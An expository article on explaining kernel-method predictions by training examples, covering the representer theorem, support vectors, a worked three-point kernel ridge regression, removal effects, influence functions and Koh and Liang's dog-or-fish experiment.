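# Interpretability of kernel methods: explaining predictions by similarity to training points, and kernel principal component analysis

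## Kernel models and what it means to explain one

A kernel method is a machine-learning method that works with data only through a kernel, a function that scores how similar two items are. The items can be rows of measurements, images, DNA sequences or molecules, as long as there is a suitable way to score their similarity. The best-known kernel method is the support vector machine, a classifier that dates from the 1990s. Kernel ridge regression predicts quantities instead of classes, and kernel principal component analysis looks for structure in data without labels. Deep neural networks have displaced these methods in many areas, but not all. In *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) describe support vector machines as still widely relied on in science and industry, and often the best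 choice for tabular data.

A trained kernel model makes a prediction by comparing a new item with its training examples, multiplying each similarity by a weight and adding up the results. Anyone with access to the model can therefore list the training examples behind a prediction and how much each contributed to the sum. Researchers disagree about whether such a list explains the prediction.

### Kernels and feature spaces

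A kernel is a symmetric function k(x, x') that is positive semi-definite. This means that for any items x_1, …, x_n and any real numbers c_1, …, c_n, the sum of c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) over all pairs is never negative. Much of the literature calls this condition "positive definite", including *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) and *Notes on Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (2025). The kernel matrix, or Gram matrix, is the table K of the values k(x_i, x_j) for all pairs of training examples.

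This condition lets us interpret similarity scores geometrically. A function k is a kernel if and only if there is a map φ that sends each item to a vector such that k(x, x') is the dot product of φ(x) and φ(x'). The space of these vectors is called the feature space. If k is such a dot product, the sum above is the squared length of the vector Σ c_i φ(x_i), so it cannot be negative. For the converse, we can take φ(x) to be the function k(·, x), which describes an item by its similarity to every possible item.

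A small example shows the map at work. Take inputs with two coordinates, x = (x₁, x₂) and z = (z₁, z₂), and let the kernel be the square of their ordinary dot product. Multiplying out gives

(x₁z₁ + x₂z₂)² = x₁²z₁² + x₂²z₂² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂.

The kernel k(x, z) = (x·z)² equals the dot product of (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂) with (z₁², z₂², √2·z₁z₂). The feature space therefore has three dimensions, one for each monomial of degree two. For x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), the ordinary dot product is 5, so the kernel value is 25. Computing it from the three features gives the same result, 9 + 4 + 12 = 25. A flat boundary in this feature space can correspond to an ellipse or a hyperbola in the original plane, so a linear method can fit curved patterns.

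The shortcut saves almost no computation with two coordinates. But with 100 input variables and a fifth power instead of a square, the feature space has about 92 million dimensions, while computing the kernel still takes only one dot product and one power.

The most widely used kernel on vectors is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x') = exp(-γ‖x - x'‖²). It equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster for larger γ. With γ = 1, two points at distance 1 have similarity 0.37 and two points at distance 2 have similarity 0.02; with γ = 0.1, the similarities are 0.90 and 0.67. The kernel can be written as exp(-γ‖x‖²) · exp(-γ‖x'‖²) · exp(2γ⟨x, x'⟩), where ⟨x, x'⟩ is the dot product. The power series of the last factor contains every power of the dot product, and hence monomials of every degree, so the feature space has infinitely many dimensions. No one can therefore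 list all of an input's coordinates in that space and read them.

### Why predictions are sums over training examples

Hofmann and colleagues introduce kernel classification with a simple rule that assigns a new item to the class whose average in feature space is closer. In terms of the kernel, the rule compares the item's average similarity to the positive examples with its average similarity to the negative ones, plus a constant. All examples in a class have the same weight.

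Here the sum over training examples is there by design. The representer theorem shows that much more elaborate training procedures end up with a sum of the same kind. Suppose that training looks for a function f in the feature space that minimises

L(f(x_1), …, f(x_n)) + g(‖f‖),

where the loss L depends on f only through its values at the training examples, and the penalty g strictly increases with the norm ‖f‖, the length of f as a vector. Then every minimiser has the form

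f(x) = Σ α_i k(x_i, x),

with one term for each training example. Kimeldorf and Wahba proved this in 1971 for squared loss and a squared norm. Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, extended it to any loss and any strictly increasing penalty.

The proof splits f into two parts, f = s + v, where s is a weighted sum of the mapped training examples φ(x_i) and v is orthogonal to all of them. The value of f at a point x is the dot product ⟨f, φ(x)⟩. At a training example x_j, the dot product of v with φ(x_j) is zero, so f(x_j), and therefore the loss, depends only on s. But ‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖v‖², so any nonzero v raises the penalty without reducing the loss. A minimiser must therefore have v = 0, which leaves f = Σ α_i φ(x_i). Taking the dot product with φ(x) gives the formula.

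If the penalty is non-decreasing but not strictly increasing, there can be minimisers without this form, although an equally good one with it always exists. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a single best solution, which requires further assumptions such as convexity. Many models include an unpenalised constant offset b, and Schölkopf and colleagues cover this case in a second theorem, with f(x) = Σ α_i k(x_i, x) + b. The offset doesn't belong to any training example, so explaining a prediction by examples always leaves b unaccounted for.

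The number α_i is the dual weight of example i, and the term α_i k(x_i, x) is that example's contribution to the prediction at x. The theorem fixes the form of the sum, but the size of the weights depends on the loss.

### Kernel ridge regression: a weight for every example

Kernel ridge regression predicts a number y by minimising squared error plus a penalty, Σ (y_i - f(x_i))² + λ‖f‖², with λ > 0. Substituting the form from the theorem turns this into a problem in n unknowns: minimise ‖y - Kα‖² + λαᵀKα. Setting the derivative to zero leads to a system of linear equations with the solution

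α = (K + λI)⁻¹ y,

where I is the identity matrix. Since Kα is just the list of the model's own predictions on its training data, the same equation rearranges to

α_i = (y_i - f(x_i)) / λ.

The dual weight of an example is its residual divided by λ. It is zero only if the model fits that example perfectly, which practically never happens on noisy data, so in general every example appears in every prediction. Reading the weights as importance can be misleading, because the examples that the model fits worst have the largest weights. Ranking training examples by weight alone therefore puts outliers at the top.

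### Support vector machines: weights at the border

The support vector machine sorts items into two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = -1, by the sign of f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ + b. Training minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 - y_i f(x_i)),

where the constant C sets how heavily errors count against the penalty. The boundary between the classes is where f(x) = 0. Around it lies a band, the margin, where f is between -1 and 1, and a smaller ‖w‖ makes this band wider. An example on the correct side and outside the band has no loss at all.

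That flat stretch in the loss is what produces zeros. By the theorem, w is a weighted sum of mapped training examples, and the conditions for an optimum settle how large each weight can be:

- If y_i f(x_i) > 1, the example is on the correct side and clear of the margin, and its weight is zero.
- If y_i f(x_i) = 1, it lies exactly on the edge of the margin, and its weight has a size between 0 and C.
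- If y_i f(x_i) < 1, it lies inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, and its weight has size C, the maximum.

Examples with non-zero weights are the support vectors. Positive examples have positive weights and negative examples negative ones, and because of the offset the weights of the two classes cancel exactly. (Most papers write the weight as α_i y_i, with α_i never negative; folding the label into α_i changes nothing but the notation.)

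Support vectors are more like the opposite of prototypes, which are the cases that best represent their class. An example deep inside its own class has weight zero however typical it is, and deleting it and retraining would give the same classifier. The maximum weight goes to examples that are too near the boundary or beyond it, and a mislabelled example is quite likely to be one of them. Van Belle, Van Calster and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Support Vector Machines*, compare explanation by prototypes to the way doctors use their experience with earlier patients to decide about a new one. In a support vector machine, however, the only earlier patients with any weight would be the borderline and misdiagnosed cases.

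The number of support vectors varies a lot. In one common variant of the method, the user chooses a number ν between 0 and 1, and Hofmann and colleagues report that ν is a lower bound on the fraction of training examples that become support vectors. With ν = 0.1 and 10,000 training examples, at least 1,000 are support vectors. The number also depends on the kernel. When γ is so large that different examples have almost no similarity, each example can be fitted only through its own term, so nearly all of them become support vectors.

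### Two kinds of question, and faithfulness

When a model classifies a patient as diabetic, a doctor may want to know which earlier patients led to this result, or which of this patient's measurements did. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the terms data attribution for explanations by training example and feature attribution for explanations by input variable. They add component attribution, which explains a prediction by internal parts of the model, such as single neurons. An ordinary kernel machine has few parts to examine in this way, because it has no learned layers between the input and the final sum over training points.

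By the representer theorem, a kernel model's prediction can be written as a sum of contributions from the training examples, which gives a data attribution with almost no extra work. Another way to measure an example's influence is the removal effect, which is how far the prediction moves when one deletes the example and refits the model. An example's contribution and its removal effect can differ.

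An explanation should be true to the model, whatever question it answers. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They illustrate the danger of confusing the two with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a plausible but unfaithful explanation of it. They argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because raters would have to know how the model reasons, and if they knew that, they would need no explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same definition for language models and notes that researchers can assess faithfulness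 only through proxies, because they cannot observe a model's decision process directly.

A kernel model computes its prediction by adding up the contributions and the offset, so they sum to the prediction exactly, but they can still mislead. One assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind existing tests of faithfulness is that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, so a faithful method should explain them in the same way. Dual weights can fail this test. An example is the squared dot product with training examples at (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, -1). Their similarities to a new point x are x₁², x₂², (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ - x₂)². The last two always add up to twice the sum of the first two, so adding 2 to each of the first two weights and subtracting 1 from each of the last two leaves every prediction unchanged. The contributions do change, however, and may even switch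 sign. Training picks out one set of weights, so the contributions are not arbitrary, but they reflect the fitting procedure as well as the function it produced. The Gaussian kernel does not have this problem as long as all the training examples are distinct.

### Are kernel models transparent?

Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider kernel machines more interpretable than deep networks because each decision breaks down into the contributions of the support vectors. They trained kernel machines with a Gaussian kernel to imitate a neural network that controls a simulated car, and offered them as a replacement for the network. Brophy and Lowd (2020), in *TREX*, call representer theorems a natural way to explain a prediction by training examples. They fit kernel models to large collections of decision trees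 only to explain the trees, and their comparison with "interpretable models" includes a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel.

Others consider the same models opaque. According to Van Belle and colleagues, people use support vector machines with nonlinear kernels as black boxes, which may be one reason such methods have had trouble entering clinical practice. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, make a similar complaint about high-stakes applications in general. They write down the same sum over training examples that the other camp finds transparent, then develop a feature attribution for it. Bley and colleagues list linear and additive models as intrinsically interpretable, but not support vector machines.

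Much of the disagreement over whether kernel models are explainable is about which question an explanation should answer. Van Belle and colleagues count a model as explainable if its decision is a sum of terms that each depend on at most two input variables. A linear kernel meets this criterion because Σ α_i ⟨x_i, x⟩ reduces to a weighted sum of the variables. The squared dot product also meets it, since its features are squares and products of pairs of variables. The Gaussian kernel generally does not, because each similarity combines all the variables into one number.

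People disagree about whether kernel models are interpretable even to someone who only wants to know about training examples. A list of a thousand support vectors is exact, but hardly anyone will read it. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) argues that in high dimensions, the training examples themselves may be too complex for a person to interpret. Its objection concerns nearest-neighbour classifiers, which decide by a vote among the most similar training examples and are traditionally considered "self-interpretable". A similarity of 0.8 between two patients also does not show how they are alike. Dahlin and colleagues compared their controllers on reward, agreement with the original network and number of parameters, so their case for interpretability rests on the model's form, not on evidence that anyone understood it better. Jacovi and Goldberg would want more evidence, because they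 think the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should be verified like any other.

The evidence suggests that how well a Gaussian kernel model can be explained through its input variables depends on the kernel's settings and the problem. Van Belle and colleagues trained support vector machines to separate points on two concentric circles, with a third, irrelevant variable, and then approximated each machine by its one- and two-variable terms. With γ = 2, the machine classified every point correctly, but the approximation agreed with it on only 41% of the training points. With a wider kernel (γ = 1/128) and a larger C, both the machine and its approximation classified every point correctly. On a harder problem, two classes rolled up in a spiral, they found no setting that gave both a good fit and an accurate approximation, because a good fit needed a narrow kernel. On real data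 about diabetes among Pima women, the approximation and the machine agreed in every case. When several settings predict equally well, the user can choose one that is easier to explain, and Van Belle and colleagues recommend trying the wider kernel.

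## Crediting training examples in a three-point model

A kernel model with three training examples can be solved by hand, and even in a model this small, an example's contribution and its removal effect can have opposite signs. Suppose the examples lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3, with labels +1, +1 and -1. The model is kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel (γ = 0.5), a ridge term λ = 0.1 and no offset, and the prediction is at x = 1.5.

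The similarity is 0.607 between the examples at 0 and 1, 0.135 between those at 1 and 3, and 0.011 between those at 0 and 3. The dual weights solve (K + 0.1·I)α = y, which is three equations:

1.1 α₁ + 0.607 α₂ + 0.011 α₃ = 1

0.607 α₁ + 1.1 α₂ + 0.135 α₃ = 1

0.011 α₁ + 0.135 α₂ + 1.1 α₃ = -1

The solution is α = (0.502, 0.756, -1.007). The new point has similarity 0.882 to the example at 1 and 0.325 to each of the other two, which are equally far from it. The prediction is therefore 0.502 · 0.325 + 0.756 · 0.882 - 1.007 · 0.325 = 0.503.

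### Three ways to divide the credit

The three products in that sum are the contributions. The same prediction can also be written as a sum over labels. Let k(x) be the list of similarities between x and the training examples. Since f(x) is the dot product of k(x) and α, and α = (K + λI)⁻¹y,

f(x) = Σ w_i(x) y_i, with w(x) = (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x).

The number w_i(x) is the label weight of example i, and w_i(x) y_i is its label term. At x = 1.5 the label weights are -0.196, 0.887 and 0.188.

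| Training example | Contribution | Label term | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| at 0, label +1 | +0.163 | -0.196 | -0.075 |
| at 1, label +1 | +0.667 | +0.887 | +0.503 |
| at 3, label -1 | -0.327 | -0.188 | -0.204 |
| Sum | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.224 |

By all three measures, the example at 1 ranks first and the example at 3 lowers the prediction. The measures differ on the example at 0.

They differ because they measure different things. A contribution is the part of the fitted model's output that comes from one example, with the dual weights held fixed. A label weight is how far the prediction would move if someone raised that example's label by one unit and refitted the model. Predictions are linear in the labels, so the effect scales with the size of the change. For instance, relabelling the example at 0 from +1 to -1 would raise the prediction by 0.392, to 0.895. The removal effect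 is the difference between the prediction and the one the model would have made if trained without the example. Much of the research on data attribution aims to estimate the removal effect, for single examples or for groups. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) describes influence functions, which approximate this effect without refitting, as by far the most widely used attribution method.

### Why deleting a positive example can raise the prediction

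The example at 0 has a positive label, a positive dual weight and a positive contribution, yet removing it raises the prediction from 0.503 to 0.578. This happens because the positive examples at 0 and 1 each supply part of the fitted curve's height around those points. Without the example at 0, the curve near 1 depends almost entirely on the example at 1, whose dual weight rises from 0.756 to 1.037.

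At x = 1.5, deleting the example at 0 removes its contribution of 0.163. The larger weight at 1 adds 0.248 and the slightly more negative weight at 3 subtracts 0.010, so the prediction rises by 0.075. The gain from the example at 1 exceeds the loss because the new point is much closer to 1 than to 0.

The negative label weight has the same cause. Raising the label at 0 by one unit changes the three dual weights by +1.313, -0.733 and +0.077. The weight at 1 has to fall because a higher bump at 0 also lifts the curve at 1, where the label has not changed. At x = 1.5, these changes shift the prediction by 0.426 - 0.647 + 0.025 = -0.196.

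Negative label weights are normal for a Gaussian kernel, even though the kernel is never negative. Sollich and Williams computed these weights for a line with 100 training points per unit length in *Using the Equivalent Kernel to Understand Gaussian Process Regression*. The weights roughly follow the curve sin(z)/z, with a peak at the new point and ripples of alternating sign on both sides.

According to *Integrated Influence* (2025), deleting an example removes only the information unique to it, since related examples retain what they share with it, and this biases the attribution. The extreme case is an exact duplicate. If the training data contain the example at 1 twice, the prediction is 0.539 and each copy contributes 0.357, but deleting one copy lowers the prediction by only 0.036. Deleting both lowers it by the full 0.539, because the remaining examples are equally far from 1.5 and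 cancel. Whether 0.036 is biased depends on the question. It is the correct effect of deleting one record, but it badly understates how much the data around 1 matter, as does the sum of the two single deletions (0.072).

### A formula for the removal effect

Removal effects in kernel ridge regression don't require any refitting. Write f₋ᵢ for the model fitted without example i, and suppose someone puts the example back with a new label, f₋ᵢ(x_i), which is exactly what that model predicts there. The model f₋ᵢ has no error on the added point and was already the best fit to the rest, so it remains the best fit. It is therefore also the full-data model with y_i replaced by f₋ᵢ(x_i). Since predictions are linear in the labels,

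f(x) - f₋ᵢ(x) = w_i(x) · r_i, where r_i = y_i - f₋ᵢ(x_i).

*Ridge Regularization* (2020) credits this argument to Golub and co-authors. What remains is to find r_i, the error that the model makes on example i when it has not been trained on it. Let B = (K + λI)⁻¹. At x = x_i the label weight is w_i(x_i) = (BK)_ii = 1 - λB_ii, and the ordinary residual y_i - f(x_i) equals λα_i. Adding the residual to the change caused by deletion gives

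r_i = λα_i + (1 - λB_ii) r_i, and so r_i = α_i / B_ii.

The removal effect at any point x is therefore

f(x) - f₋ᵢ(x) = w_i(x) α_i / B_ii.

Sundararajan and Keerthi used the formula for r_i to choose kernel settings in *Predictive Approaches For Choosing Hyperparameters in Gaussian Processes*. *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (2022) proves a leave-one-out formula for kernel regression. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) uses a standard identity for updating a matrix inverse to derive the matching result for the coefficients of linear ridge regression.

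In the three-point model, the diagonal of B is (1.313, 1.333, 0.928), which gives r = (0.383, 0.567, -1.086). For the example at 0, the effect is -0.196 · 0.383 = -0.075, as in the table.

A label term is w_i(x) times the label, while a removal effect is w_i(x) times the difference between the label and what the other examples predict at that example's location. The examples at 1 and 3 predict 0.617 at 0, so the label +1 there exceeds their prediction by only 0.383. Because the Gaussian kernel is positive, an example's contribution and removal effect have opposite signs exactly when α_i is nonzero and the label weight w_i(x) is negative.

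Deleting an example also changes how certain a model is. A Gaussian process is a probabilistic model whose mean prediction equals that of kernel ridge regression when the ridge term equals the assumed noise variance. In *Forgetting to Improve*, Wendl, Englesson and colleagues (2026) show that deleting example i raises the variance of the Gaussian process's prediction at x by w_i(x)²/B_ii if the noise level stays fixed. At x = 1.5 the increases are 0.029, 0.591 and 0.038, whatever the labels are. The increase can't be negative, so with fixed noise no example makes the model less certain. In practice people often estimate the noise from the same data, and examples that the kernel can't account for raise the estimate. Wendl and colleagues delete such examples one at a time until, by their measure, further deletion would not reduce uncertainty in the region of interest. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic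 Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) also scores examples by how much uncertainty their absence adds. Such scores help decide which data to keep, but they don't show whether an example pushed the prediction up or down.

### Deletion in a support vector machine

Franc, Laskov and Müller (2008) point out in *Stopping Conditions for Exact Computation of Leave-One-Out Error in Support Vector Machines* that training a support vector machine without one example is the same problem as training it on all the data with that example's dual weight forced to zero. If the weight was already zero, the old solution is still allowed and still the best, so removing an example that is not a support vector does not change the solution.

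Rosenberg's course note *SVM* proves part of this without dual weights. An example strictly beyond the margin still has zero loss after any small change to the classifier, so dropping it leaves the objective unchanged near the optimum. Because the objective is convex, the optimum stays where it is. Rosenberg leaves open what happens to examples exactly on the margin with zero weight, but the argument from forced weights covers them too.

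With a linear kernel instead of the Gaussian one, C = 1 and an offset, the support vector machine for the same three points is f(x) = 2 - x, and its boundary is halfway between 1 and 3. The example at 0 has weight zero, so deleting it leaves f(1.5) at 0.5. Deleting the example at 1 instead moves the boundary to 1.5, so the prediction there drops to 0, and the example at 0 becomes a support vector. A zero weight therefore means that an example can be removed without changing the predictions as long as the others remain.

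Support vectors have no equally simple formula, because deleting one can change which other examples have non-zero weights. Franc and colleagues sped up the refitting by a factor of up to 13, but they could stop computing once they knew the predicted class of the deleted example, which was all they needed. Measuring the size of a removal effect requires the refitted value itself.

### Do axioms settle the matter?

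Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, start from properties that they think any explanation by training examples should have. In plain terms, their six axioms are:

- Efficiency: the credits of all the examples add up to the prediction.
- Self-explanation: an example with no credit for the prediction at its own position has no credit for any other prediction.
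- Symmetric zero: if two examples each have credit for their own predictions, and one has none for the other's, then the reverse is also true.
- Symmetric cycle: multiplying the credits around a closed loop of examples gives the same product in both directions.
- Continuity: a very small change in the new item changes the credits very little.
- Irreducibility: for any set of examples, the table of their credits for one another's predictions has a determinant of at least zero.

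By their theorem, an explanation satisfies the last five axioms if and only if each credit has the form α_i K(x_i, x), for some weights α_i and some continuous kernel K. The efficiency axiom also requires the credits to sum to the prediction.

If the credits have this form, then i's credit for the prediction at j, divided by j's credit for the prediction at i, equals α_i/α_j. The proof starts from these ratios and constructs the weights. It sets one weight to 1 and finds the others by multiplying ratios along a path from example to example. The cycle axiom ensures that every path leads to the same weights.

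Irreducibility, at least as Tsai and colleagues state it, is the easiest of the theorem's conditions to criticize. It requires the determinant to be nonnegative, and for a single example the determinant is that example's credit for its own prediction. But the example at 3 contributes -1.007 to its own prediction, and every negative support vector in a Gaussian support vector machine violates the condition in the same way. Applying the condition to the similarities alone would avoid this problem, but it would assume the split into weight and similarity that the theorem is supposed to derive.

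Symmetric zero is also open to doubt. In a vote among the two nearest training examples, where an example counts as its own neighbour, the example at 1 affects the prediction at 3, but the example at 3 doesn't affect the prediction at 1, because the two nearest examples there are those at 0 and 1. Assigning credit this way seems to describe the vote correctly. The vote also violates continuity, because as the point being predicted moves, a vote can pass from one example to another at a single point. The cycle axiom is harder to judge, since few people have intuitions about products of credits around a loop. Tsai and colleagues compare it to a conservation law, but this explains what the axiom does more than why anyone should accept it.

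Efficiency is a reasonable requirement for dividing up an output, but not for studying deletion. The removal effects in the table add up to 0.224, and there is no reason they should add up to 0.503.

Even a reader who accepts the general form has not yet chosen a measure, because the theorem says "some" kernel and not the model's own. Consider

K′(x, x′) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x′).

This is a valid kernel whenever K can be inverted, as it can here, and K′(x_i, x) is the label weight w_i(x). Label terms therefore also have the form in the theorem, with the labels as weights, and so do removal effects, with weights α_i/B_ii. Efficiency rules out removal effects, but contributions and label terms both satisfy it because they add up to the prediction, even though they disagree about whether the example at 0 raised or lowered it.

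Tsai and colleagues used a deletion test to compare explanations of neural networks. They removed the training examples with the most negative credit, retrained, and measured how far the prediction rose. This tests an explanation against removal effects. In the three-point model, contributions would do only moderately well on this test. They correctly give a negative sign to the example at 3, but not to the example at 0, whose deletion also raises the prediction.

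### Very narrow and very wide kernels

Changing γ while keeping the data and the ridge term fixed changes the contributions at x = 1.5 enormously:

| γ | Example at 0 | Example at 1 | Example at 3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000 | +0.075 | 0.000 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | +0.163 | +0.667 | -0.327 | 0.503 |
| approaching 0 | +6.774 | +6.774 | -13.226 | 0.323 |

With γ = 10, the training examples have almost no similarity to one another, so each dual weight is close to y_i/1.1. Virtually all the credit goes to the nearest example. This explanation is very easy to read, but the model has learned little beyond its three data points, and at larger γ its prediction at 1.5 shrinks to zero. The measures also now agree. Without overlap between the examples, the others cannot compensate when one is removed, so contribution, label term and removal effect all reduce to y_i k(x_i, x)/1.1.

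As γ approaches zero, every similarity approaches 1, so the model barely distinguishes the examples. It predicts nearly the same value everywhere, the sum of the labels divided by 3.1. The label terms are +0.323, +0.323 and -0.323, which sensibly describe a model that just averages labels. The contributions add up to the same prediction, but one is about 41 times as large as the prediction, and they nearly cancel. A larger ridge term reduces this cancellation. With λ = 1, the contributions are +0.75, +0.75 and -1.25, for a prediction of 0.25.

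The wider kernels that Van Belle and colleagues recommended for explaining predictions by input variable can therefore make the contributions of training examples much harder to interpret, at least when the ridge term stays fixed.

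## The training images behind a dog-or-fish classifier

With the three-point model, we asked how a prediction would change if one training example were missing. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated this change to compare a kernel machine with a deep network. Both models were trained to tell dogs from fish on the same 900 images per class from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The kernel machine was a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel on the pixels. The network was Inception v3, then a leading image classifier. Koh and Liang trained only its top layer and left the weights in the other layers unchanged. They then chose a fish image that both models classified correctly and estimated how much each training image had helped each model classify it.

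### Influence functions

Retraining without each image in turn is slow, and for large networks it is usually out of reach, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out. An influence function estimates the outcome from the trained model alone. Suppose that training minimises the average loss

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(z_i, θ),

where θ is the list of the model's parameters, z_i is a training example with its label, and L includes any penalty. Let θ̂ be the minimiser. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. If the parameters change by Δ, the gradient at the new minimum must be zero:

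∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.

Since ∇R(θ̂) = 0, we can approximate ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) by HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂. Replacing ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) by ∇L(z, θ̂) causes an error only of order ε². This leaves

Δ ≈ -ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

This is a Newton step, which approximates the loss around θ̂ by a parabola and jumps to the parabola's lowest point. Deleting z corresponds to ε = -1/n. By the chain rule, the loss on a test example changes by the dot product of its gradient with Δ, so deleting z changes that loss by about

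(1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Koh and Liang call z helpful if this number is positive, which means the model would do worse on the test example without z, and harmful if it is negative.

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example using the curvature of the full training loss, which still includes that example's share. The resulting error is small when each example contributes little to the total, but it is large in the three-point model. In kernel ridge regression, the estimate equals the exact removal effect multiplied by 1 - w_i(x_i), where w_i(x_i) is the example's label weight at its own position. These weights are 0.87, 0.87 and 0.91 for the three examples, so influence functions give -0.010, +0.067 and -0.019, while the true effects are -0.075, +0.503 and -0.204. The signs and ranking are right, but the sizes are far too small. More data usually reduces the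 error, but not if the Gaussian kernel is very narrow.

### A smoothed loss for support vector machines

The derivation requires the loss to have a second derivative. The hinge loss of a support vector machine, max(0, 1 - s) with s = y f(x), has none at s = 1, and its second derivative is zero everywhere else. H then contains only the curvature of the penalty, so the estimate ignores how the other training examples limit the change. If the machine has no offset, the estimated effect on f(x) of deleting a support vector inside the margin is essentially that example's contribution, α_i k(x_i, x).

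Koh and Liang tried this unsmoothed version on a linear support vector machine that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, and it considerably overestimated the effect of retraining. This suggests that contributions overestimate the effect of removing training points on real data too.

To fix the problem, Koh and Liang replaced the hinge with t · log(1 + exp((1 - s)/t)), a smooth curve that approaches the hinge as t shrinks. With t = 0.001, its second derivative is 250 at s = 1 but below 0.05 at s = 0.99. Examples on the edge of the margin therefore add a lot of curvature to H, and almost no others add any. This makes sense because these are the examples whose dual weights can adjust when another example is removed. They used the smooth loss only to calculate influence and kept the weights of the ordinary support vector machine.

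Koh and Liang checked the method on a randomly chosen digit that the linear machine had misclassified. For each of the 100 most influential training images, they removed the image, retrained and compared the actual change in loss with the estimate. The correlation was 0.95 with t = 0.001 and 0.91 with t = 0.1. This is good evidence for a linear machine on digits, but they report no such check for the Gaussian-kernel machine on dogs and fish. The network's top layer needs no smoothing because its loss is already smooth, and the estimates closely matched retraining for a model of that type on digits.

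### What helped each model recognise the fish

A training image's influence on the kernel machine's prediction fell with its pixel distance from the test image, and distant images had almost none. Nearby fish were mostly helpful and nearby dogs mostly harmful. Koh and Liang compare the machine to a soft nearest-neighbour rule and judge that the two most helpful training images resembled the test image only superficially.

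The network's influences depended much less on pixel distance. Its two most helpful training images shared the distinctive characteristics of clownfish. Images of both fish and dogs could be helpful or harmful, and some of the most helpful showed dogs.

It may seem odd that a picture of a dog can help a model recognise a fish, but the formula allows it. Write h(x) for the features that the frozen layers compute from an image, and label fish +1 and dogs -1. For the network's top layer, deleting training image i changes the test loss by about

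(1/n) · y_i y · p_i p · h(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ h(x_i),

where p_i and p are the probabilities that the model gives to the wrong class for the training image and the test image. For a dog and a fish, y_i y is -1, so the dog is helpful whenever h(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ h(x_i) is negative.

The plain dot product h(x)ᵀh(x_i) can't be negative here, because Inception's final features are averages of non-negative activations. A list of contributions would therefore count every dog as evidence against a fish. With H⁻¹, a dog image can support a fish prediction, because H⁻¹ accounts for how the other training images would shift the model if that image were removed. The example at 0 in the three-point model had a positive contribution and a negative removal effect for the same reason. Koh and Liang show the same effect on handwritten digits, where pixel values are also never negative. Without H⁻¹, every training image with the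 same label as the test image appears helpful, but many of them are harmful.

### A comparison of two similarity measures

This experiment is weak evidence that kernel machines match images superficially while deep networks recognise what is in them. The evidence comes from one test image, chosen because both models classified it correctly, and Koh and Liang don't report the kernel machine's overall accuracy. The network classified 591 of 600 test images correctly.

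The larger problem is that both models are kernel models. Training only the top layer of a network amounts to logistic regression on the frozen features, as Koh and Liang say. With the usual squared penalty, the output is, by the representer theorem, a weighted sum of the dot products h(x_i)ᵀh(x) plus an offset. So the experiment mostly compares a Gaussian kernel on pixels with a linear kernel on Inception's features.

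The result for the support vector machine is unsurprising. A Gaussian kernel on pixels is by definition a function of pixel distance, so distant images can have little influence. The result for the network is more informative, but it doesn't show whether the features or the shape of the kernel made the difference. Testing a Gaussian kernel on the features and a linear kernel on the pixels would have helped to separate the two, but Koh and Liang tried neither. I think the features probably explain why the clownfish images were influential, since a kernel on pixels has no obvious way to match clownfish in different poses and against different backgrounds.

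The explanation of the network also omits most of its training data. Influence computed over 1,800 images shows how the top layer learned to separate dogs from fish, but the list excludes the many other images used earlier to train the features.

A learned similarity also makes such a list harder to interpret, because two training images can look identical to a person and be far apart for the model. Koh and Liang altered training images so slightly that the change was invisible, retrained the top layer and checked whether the prediction for a chosen test image flipped. Altering a single training image flipped the prediction for 335 of the 591 test images (57%), and altering ten flipped it for all but one. The alterations moved the images by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but by about that whole distance when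 measured in Inception's features.

### A network that classifies by support vectors

Koh and Liang used training data to explain a network that was already trained. In *SIC*, Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025) built an image network that itself classifies by similarity to training images. SIC turns each image into a list of non-negative features and stores three support vectors for every class. To score a class, it adds up the new image's similarities to that class's three support vectors, divides the sum by a fixed number, and adds a constant. A reader can check the whole calculation because it uses only three similarities per class.

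SIC's similarity is the length of the new image's feature vector times the squared cosine of the angle between that vector and the support vector. The measure is not symmetric, so it is not strictly a kernel. But the length is the same for every class, so the ranking of the classes depends only on the squared cosines, and the squared cosine is a kernel.

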